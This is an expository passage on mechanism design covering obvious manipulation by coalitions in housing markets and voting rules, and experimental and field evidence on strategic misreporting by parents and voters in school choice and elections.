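Doi and colleagues and Arribillaga and colleagues independently arrived at the same definition for people who lie together. A coalition is a group whose members know one another's preferences and commit to a joint report, but know nothing about what outsiders will report. In voting, where preferences are strict, a false joint report is an obvious group manipulation if at least one of these conditions holds:

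- honesty may lead to an outcome that every member likes less than every possible outcome of the lie;
- the lie may lead to an outcome that every member likes better than every possible outcome of honesty.

An obvious group manipulation is a lie that a coalition can recognise as sometimes profitable from its option sets alone. For a coalition of one, this is Troyan and Morrill's definition of an obvious manipulation. When the coalition includes everybody, each joint report has a single outcome, so a rule must be efficient to pass the test. Both teams also show that the theorem about indistinguishable mechanisms carries over to groups.

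In a housing market, people care only about their own house, so they may be indifferent between two outcomes. Doi and colleagues therefore require only that some members of the group gain and none lose in these comparisons.

The mechanism that lets Rosa and Sam trade first fails this test. Suppose Sam and Tara each like the other's house best. If they form a coalition and Sam claims to prefer his own house to Rosa's, he doesn't trade with Rosa and is certain to swap with Tara, whatever Rosa reports. If they are honest, Sam may end up with Rosa's house. Tara doesn't have to lie, but Sam needs to know what she wants. The same mechanism would fail NOM with groups if Sam and Tara were in one group and Rosa in another.

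Doi and colleagues prove that top trading cycles is the only individually rational and pair-efficient mechanism without obvious group manipulations. Their proof uses an old result that the outcome of top trading cycles is the only one that no coalition can improve on by trading among its own members. So if a mechanism ever produces a different outcome, some coalition could do better by trading on its own. Its members can secure that trade if each ranks first the house she would get from it and ranks her own house second. Individual rationality then keeps their houses within the coalition, and efficiency ensures that they make the trade, whatever the outsiders report.

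The theorem still holds if one replaces pair efficiency with the requirement that every assignment of houses be possible. The original version also holds when people have single-dipped preferences.

In housing markets, every reasonable mechanism thus passes the individual test, but only top trading cycles passes once coalitions are considered. Strategy-proofness already singled out that mechanism, so the group test gives designers of these markets no more freedom than strategy-proofness does.

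The two requirements are still different. Suppose Rosa always keeps her house and her report decides whether Sam and Tara swap. Nobody can affect their own house, so the mechanism is strategy-proof, but Rosa can lie to get Sam the house he wants without giving up her own. Now suppose everyone passes their house to the next person in a circle if an odd number would gain, and otherwise nobody moves. This mechanism isn't strategy-proof, but it has no obvious group manipulations, because any outsider can change whether the number is odd. Neither mechanism is individually rational.

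### Tops-only rules

In voting, Arribillaga and colleagues begin with tops-only rules, which use only the voters' first choices. Many of these rules pass the individual test. But when there are at least three alternatives and any of them can win, the only tops-only rules without obvious group manipulations are dictatorships.

The proof takes an efficient tops-only rule without obvious group manipulations and shows that it must be strategy-proof.

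1. Suppose a wins, and take a smallest set K of its voters whose votes are enough for a to win against some votes by the others. Those others have left a possible without voting for it. If different votes of theirs could exclude a, and they all ranked it last, switching to those votes would be an obvious group manipulation. So they can't exclude a. Since no smaller set is enough, a wins whenever the members of K vote for it and nobody else does.
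2. Two such sets for different alternatives must share a member. Otherwise, one set could vote for x and the other for z while everybody else voted for a third alternative, and both x and z would have to win.
3. The members of K can therefore make a win whatever the others do. If z could win against their votes, there would be a set of this kind for z with no member in K.
4. A coalition that prefers another outcome to a contains nobody who honestly votes for a. It can't change the votes of K, so a still wins.

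The rule is therefore strategy-proof, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it is dictatorial. Step 2 requires a third alternative. With only two, even the stronger group test doesn't exclude every absurd rule. The odd-number rule passes it if the number of voters is odd and at least three, because any voter outside the group can reverse the result.

### Rules that obey majorities

A rule satisfies the majority criterion if an alternative wins whenever more than half the voters rank it first. Plurality satisfies it, and so does every rule that elects the alternative that beats all others in pairwise majority votes whenever there is one. Unlike tops-only rules, some of these rules use voters' full rankings, but this rarely helps.

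Suppose nine voters divide into three blocks of three.

| Block | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

If a wins, blocks 2 and 3 both prefer c to a. Together they have six votes, so they can make c win by ranking it first, whatever block 1 does. This lie is an obvious group manipulation because it guarantees them c, when voting truthfully may give them a. In the same way, blocks 1 and 3 can secure a if b wins, and blocks 1 and 2 can secure b if c wins.

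The argument works whenever the voters can be divided into three blocks so that any two blocks form a majority. With three or more voters, this is impossible only when there are exactly four, because two of the blocks would then have one member each. If those four voters have four alternatives, a cycle with one voter per block works instead, because three of the four voters always prefer some alternative to the winner. So with at least three voters and three alternatives, every rule that satisfies the majority criterion has an obvious group manipulation, except possibly when there are exactly four voters and three alternatives.

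In that case, some rules do pass. Consider a scoring rule that gives 1 point for first place, t points for second and none for third, with a fixed order for ties. Arribillaga and colleagues prove that it has no obvious group manipulations if and only if

1/2 ≤ t < 2/3.

When t is below 1/2, two voters who share a last choice can together keep it from winning. Suppose their rankings are a, b, c and b, a, c, and c loses all ties. If they vote honestly and the other two voters submit c, a, b and c, b, a, then c wins with 2 points to 1 + 2t for each of the others. If the first two instead both rank a first and c last, a gets at least 2 points and c at most 2, so c can't win however the other two vote.

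When t is at least 2/3 but below 1, three voters who agree completely can keep their second choice from winning. Suppose t is 3/4 and all three rank a first, b second and c third. If the fourth voter reports b, c, a, then b wins with 3.25 points to a's 3. If one of the three moves b to last place, b can get at most 2.5 points and a is certain to win. When t is 1, the rule isn't efficient.

The range includes the Borda rule, where t is 1/2. The exception shows that a rule can be efficient, treat voters alike, respect majorities and have no obvious manipulations by any coalition.

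In most electorates, the Borda rule is not tops-only and is not guaranteed to satisfy the majority criterion, so neither impossibility theorem covers it. Arribillaga and colleagues leave for future work a general description of which scoring rules pass the test. But their argument with three blocks also works for Borda with nine voters and three alternatives. Two blocks can together give their preferred alternative 12 points and split their second places so that each of the others gets 3. The third block can add at most 6 points to either, so neither can win. The same calculation works whenever the number of voters is a multiple of three, so the Borda rule is obviously manipulable by groups in all these cases.

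### How large must the coalition be?

Plurality fails once a coalition includes at least half the voters. Suppose five people vote and ties go to the option that comes first alphabetically. In a coalition of three, two members rank b, c, a, and the third ranks c, b, a. They consider all voting for b.

| Votes of the two outsiders | Winner if the three are honest | Winner if all three vote for b |
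|---|---|---|
| both for a | a | b |
| both for c | c | b |
| any others | b | b |

All three rank a last, and voting together for b excludes a, so this is an obvious group manipulation. The manipulation isn't always good for the third member, who loses her favourite in the second row.

No two voters could do the same, because the other three could make any alternative win by all voting for it. Every joint report by two voters therefore has the same option set.

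With four voters, two are enough because of the tie-break. If two voters rank c, a, b and vote honestly, b may win a tie with c. If they both vote for a instead, a is certain to win, because it has two votes and wins every tie.

The smallest coalition with an obvious group manipulation depends on the rule:

| Rule | With n voters | With nine voters |
|---|---|---|
| Any efficient, non-dictatorial tops-only rule | at most n − 1 | at most 8 |
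| One voter decides unless all the others agree on something else | n − 1 | 8 |
| Any rule satisfying the majority criterion, if n is odd | (n + 1)/2 | 5 |
| Plurality | n/2, rounded up | 5 |
| Voting by quota, with quota q for every candidate | the smaller of q and n − q + 1 | 5 if q is 5, 2 if q is 2 |

All rows assume at least three alternatives, and the first three also assume at least three voters. For an even number of voters n, Arribillaga and colleagues show that, apart from the exceptional case, a rule satisfying the majority criterion fails against some coalition of n/2 or n/2 + 1 members, depending on the rule.

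The rule in the second row resists larger coalitions than plurality does, but only because it gives one designated voter so much power. If the other eight split between b and c and all rank a last, the designated voter can still choose a. If all eight vote for b, b wins. A coalition of seven never has an obvious manipulation, since two outsiders are enough to prevent one. So a rule's resistance to coalitions is a poor guide to how fairly it shares power.

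Some inefficient, non-dictatorial rules resist obvious manipulation by every coalition smaller than the whole electorate. One such rule numbers the alternatives from 0 to m − 1, adds up the numbers of the voters' first choices, and elects the alternative whose number is the remainder after division by m. Any single voter outside a coalition can bring about any result, so the coalition can't rule out any alternative. The rule is inefficient because a different alternative may win even when everybody votes for the same one.

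Coalition size also helps distinguish rules that pass the individual test. With five voters, two can obviously manipulate the rule that elects the second-lowest vote, but the median takes three. For voting by quota, the formula gives the same number as Yoshimura's measure of how many other ballots a lone voter must know.

### What remains of the escape from dictatorship

Among tops-only rules and rules that satisfy the majority criterion, some non-dictatorial rules are not obviously manipulable by individuals, and some are not obviously manipulable by small coalitions either. Large coalitions can obviously manipulate all of these non-dictatorial rules, except when there are four voters and three alternatives.

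How much this matters depends partly on what the coalition does. A majority that makes c win because it prefers c to a is using a power that the majority criterion is meant to give it. A designer who wants that criterion can hardly object to every use of that power. In the plurality example, the three voters merely stop splitting their votes between b and c. Their lie may even help if the aim is to avoid electing a candidate whom most voters rank last.

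It also matters whether a coalition can form. The definition assumes that members know one another's true preferences and keep to their agreement. The third member in the plurality example must give up her vote for c, and she might regret this if both outsiders vote for c. Three people on a committee of five may be able to agree, but half of a large electorate would find it much harder without a party or other organisation to coordinate them.

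The impossibility results also assume that voters may have any preferences. If preferences are single-peaked, the median rule is safe against joint lies by coalitions of any size, and some rules that aren't strategy-proof also pass the group test. Arribillaga and colleagues give an example with three alternatives in the order a, b, c and an odd number of voters, at least three. The rule elects c if everybody ranks it first, a if an odd number of voters rank a first, and b otherwise.

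## Do people find the obvious manipulations and miss the others?

Troyan and Morrill's theorem is about an imagined agent who knows only her option sets. The prediction that real people lie only when a lie is obvious is a separate empirical claim.

The imagined agent is plausible, since Li cites several experiments in which people found it hard to reason case by case about hypothetical situations. But the theorem doesn't settle whether such a person will tell the truth or lie on a hunch when no manipulation is obvious.

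### What parents did in Boston

*Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) looked for strategic behaviour in Boston's records for 2001–02. School officials had doubted that parents were gaming the mechanism. But when the economists asked whether every family near the Lyndon, the most popular elementary school, ranked it first, the officials said of course not, because nobody could get in without priority.

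The district's own guide advised families to consider less popular schools. A parents' group suggested that families either use their first choice on a school they liked that few others wanted, or rank a popular school first and a less popular one second.

Some families seem to have used the second strategy. At the Lyndon, 151 families ranked it first and only 45 ranked it second. At the Quincy, another popular school, the numbers were 187 and 35. Both schools filled in the first round, so ranking either one second wasted that choice.

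This strategy is not an obvious manipulation. Suppose Dana's true first and second choices are both popular, and she moves a less popular school into second place. Her best possible outcome is her first choice, whether she lies or not. In the worst case, other families fill every school on her list in the first round, so the order of her lower choices makes no difference. The lie works only because parents know which schools are popular, and the agent in the theorem doesn't have that information.

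The obvious manipulation under the Boston mechanism is to rank first a school where the child's priority guarantees a seat. Many families submitted lists that fit this pattern. Most of those who named only one middle or high school, for example, chose one where their child had guaranteed priority. But they may have wanted that school anyway, and the records don't show true preferences.

Other families missed lies that would have helped them. The Timilty, a middle school open to the whole city, had 263 places. It filled up in the first round, with 618 families ranking it first, yet another 536 ranked it second. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues suggest that parents may hear less about citywide schools from their neighbours. They also found that, of 159 elementary pupils who got none of the schools they had listed, 64 per cent would have got one if they had dropped the schools with too many first-choice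 applicants from the top of their lists. Most needed to drop only their first choice.

### Testing mechanisms without obvious manipulations

In laboratory experiments, researchers know participants' true preferences because they pay each participant according to the school he or she gets. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) reports that such experiments consistently find much more lying under the Boston mechanism than under deferred acceptance. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that obviousness matters, because deferred acceptance is strategy-proof as well as not obviously manipulable. Cake-cutting avoids this problem, because people lie less often under leftmost leaves than under some older procedures, though none of these is strategy-proof.

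A more informative comparison is between deferred acceptance and a mechanism that people can manipulate, but not obviously. *School Choice with Consent* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, 2024) compares it with efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. Participants played 20 rounds in groups of five, with five one-seat schools. They knew everyone's preferences and priorities, and the researchers didn't advise them on whether to report their own preferences honestly.

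In the first experiment, none of the 500 participants could gain by lying under either mechanism if the others were honest. The second experiment had 470 participants in two other markets, where some could gain by lying under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism.

Freer and colleagues instead had each participant rank seven schools once, in groups of 18. They recruited 324 parents and, for comparison, 216 students, and paid £55 to anyone who got their first choice. Participants knew their own priorities, the number of seats at each school and how many others liked each school best. The parents used deferred acceptance, the efficiency-adjusted version or the rank-minimising mechanism.

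The table shows the share of honest reports.

| Setting | Deferred acceptance | Efficiency-adjusted | Rank-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerrone and colleagues, nobody can gain by lying | 44% | 67% | – |
| Cerrone and colleagues, some can gain, first market | 55% | 70% | – |
| Cerrone and colleagues, some can gain, second market | 55% | 64% | – |
| Freer and colleagues, parents | 26% | 29% | 23% |

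Neither Cerrone's experiments nor Freer's found that giving up strategy-proofness led to more lying. People in Cerrone's were more honest under the mechanism that isn't strategy-proof, and the differences between mechanisms in Freer's were not statistically significant.

But both found a lot of lying even where there was no obvious manipulation. Misunderstanding the rules can't easily explain this, since 88 per cent of Freer's participants passed a quiz on them. People who scored higher on a reasoning test were less honest.

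Few of these lies seem to have come from spotting a real opportunity. Among Freer's participants, false reports helped the people who made them only under the rank-minimising mechanism, and only 6 per cent of them did so. In Cerrone's second experiment, the participants who lied most under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism were among those who could gain by lying. But people in the same positions also lied most under deferred acceptance, where no lie could help them, so they may not have recognised the opportunity. Another group who could have gained under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism rarely lied.

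Cerrone and colleagues suggest that people may be honest under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism because it is too complex to game. Their results also suggest that some people lie for reasons other than gain. When participants could choose whether to waive their priorities, 71 per cent were honest, compared with 62 per cent when the mechanism waived them automatically. Nobody could gain by lying in either version. The researchers think some people may have resented losing the choice.

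Neither experiment included an obviously manipulable mechanism. A direct test would compare an obviously manipulable mechanism with one that is manipulable but not obviously so, using participants who knew only their option sets.

### What failed lies cost

A lie can make the outcome worse even if it doesn't help the person who tells it, because an outcome that is efficient for the preferences people report may be inefficient for their true ones. This matters because efficiency was the main reason to accept a weaker test than strategy-proofness.

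In Cerrone's first experiment, the efficiency-adjusted mechanism still produced an efficient assignment 59 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for deferred acceptance. In Freer's experiment, it almost never did. Parents got their 2.74th choice on average, compared with their 2.84th under deferred acceptance, a difference that could be due to chance. The rank-minimising mechanism improved the average to 2.35, but half the participants missed out on a school they preferred to their own, even though they had a better claim to a seat there than someone who got in.

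Under deferred acceptance, most lies did not change the result. Under the other two mechanisms, significantly more people hurt themselves by lying. Freer and colleagues therefore see two separate advantages in deferred acceptance: no lie can help, and most lies do no harm. A mechanism can satisfy non-obvious manipulability (NOM) without having either advantage.

### Lying when no lie can help

People lie under mechanisms that satisfy NOM, but they also lie under strategy-proof ones, so lying alone is not reason enough to reject NOM. Guillen and Hakimov (2025), in *Not quite the best response*, note that the rate of truth-telling varies widely across experiments with strategy-proof mechanisms. For deferred acceptance, Freer and colleagues report rates from 16 to over 90 per cent.

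This also happens when much more is at stake. *Strategic behavior in a strategy proof environment* studies applicants to graduate programmes in psychology in Israel. Some programmes offered the same place with and without funding, and an honest applicant would presumably rank the funded place higher. But in 137 of the 704 lists where the researchers could check this, the applicant ranked the unfunded place higher or left out the funded one. The applicants were well educated, and the organisers had told them that honesty was the best strategy.

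So the prediction that people lie only when a lie is obvious is wrong. But both school-choice experiments support a narrower claim, that replacing a strategy-proof mechanism with one that is only non-obviously manipulable need not make people lie more. This doesn't mean that every non-obviously manipulable mechanism is safe. Cerrone and colleagues cite research by Budish and Cantillon on Harvard Business School, where students in effect took turns choosing courses. This is close to round-robin, which has no obvious manipulations when people divide indivisible items. The students' manipulations caused significant losses, although the students still did better than they would have under a well-known strategy-proof alternative.

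### What people know about one another

Someone who knew every outcome a report can lead to would probably have some idea of how likely those outcomes are. The records kept by the parents' group in Troyan and Morrill's example would also show which schools fill up every year, but a rare worst case might never appear in them.

A lie can become an obvious manipulation when a pupil knows even a little about the others' preferences. Under school-proposing deferred acceptance, Dana normally risks getting no school if she lies by listing only her favourite, A. But suppose she knows that one of the other two pupils ranks B first and the other ranks C first. Everybody can then have a seat at their first choice, so Dana is certain to get A by listing only A, whereas she may still get only B if she is honest.

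Reveler (2019), in *Low Information Manipulations of Stable School Choice Mechanisms*, proves a general version of this. If pupils know how many others rank each school first, then under a mild technical condition every stable mechanism except student-proposing deferred acceptance is obviously manipulable. The theorem doesn't cover efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which isn't stable.

Families sometimes have this information. Wake County, North Carolina, used the Boston mechanism, and its application website showed how many pupils had ranked each school first. Families could change their lists for two weeks, and some removed popular schools from the top shortly before the deadline. Pupils whose families logged in more than once were 9.6 percentage points more likely to get one of their preferred schools.

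Freer's participants also knew how many others liked each school best, and Cerrone's knew everybody's full preferences, so their failure to find profitable lies can't be due to the complete ignorance the theorem assumes. For these mechanisms, the difficulty of working out what a lie would do may protect against manipulation even when people know a good deal about one another's preferences.

Practice doesn't necessarily remove that difficulty. *Boston versus deferred acceptance in an interim setting* (2016) finds that when the strategies predicted by theory don't include honesty, people fail to settle on them, even in simple settings with plenty of repetition and feedback. In Cerrone's first experiment, honesty fell steeply over the first few rounds under every mechanism, perhaps because people wanted to see what would happen if they tried something else.

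Advice may matter more, because one person who understands the mechanism can tell everybody else what to do. The families in the Boston parents' group didn't each need to work out a strategy. *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms* (Hermstrüwer, 2019) tested the effects of explaining the mechanism, the best strategies or both. Cerrone and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people tend to treat hints about profitable lies as an invitation to lie.

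### Why tactical voting is different

In elections, even the narrower claim fails. Supporters of a candidate with no chance often vote for somebody else, a manipulation that plurality allows but the test doesn't count as obvious. Aziz and Lam acknowledge that people generally consider plurality one of the easiest rules to manipulate. They defend the assumption that voters don't know how others will vote by arguing that voters usually can't see one another's ballots. But polls can still show voters which candidates are likely to win.

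Adding polls to the model doesn't fully solve the problem. Voter 3 likes c best, then b, then a. If she knows that the other two will split between a and b, voting for b is an obvious manipulation, because it changes the winner from a to b for certain. But real polls are rarely so exact. Suppose a large electorate is almost evenly divided between a and b, and c is far behind. Whether she votes for c or b, her worst case is that a wins and her best case is that b wins, so voting for b still isn't an obvious manipulation by Troyan and Morrill's definition.

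Yet this is the easiest kind of tactical vote to understand. The voter needs to know only that c, her favourite, can't win, not how everybody else will vote. Troyan and Morrill's test doesn't classify this lie as obvious, but it is a dominating manipulation in Conitzer, Walsh and Xia's sense because, given what she knows from the polls, voting for b never hurts her and sometimes helps by deciding the election.
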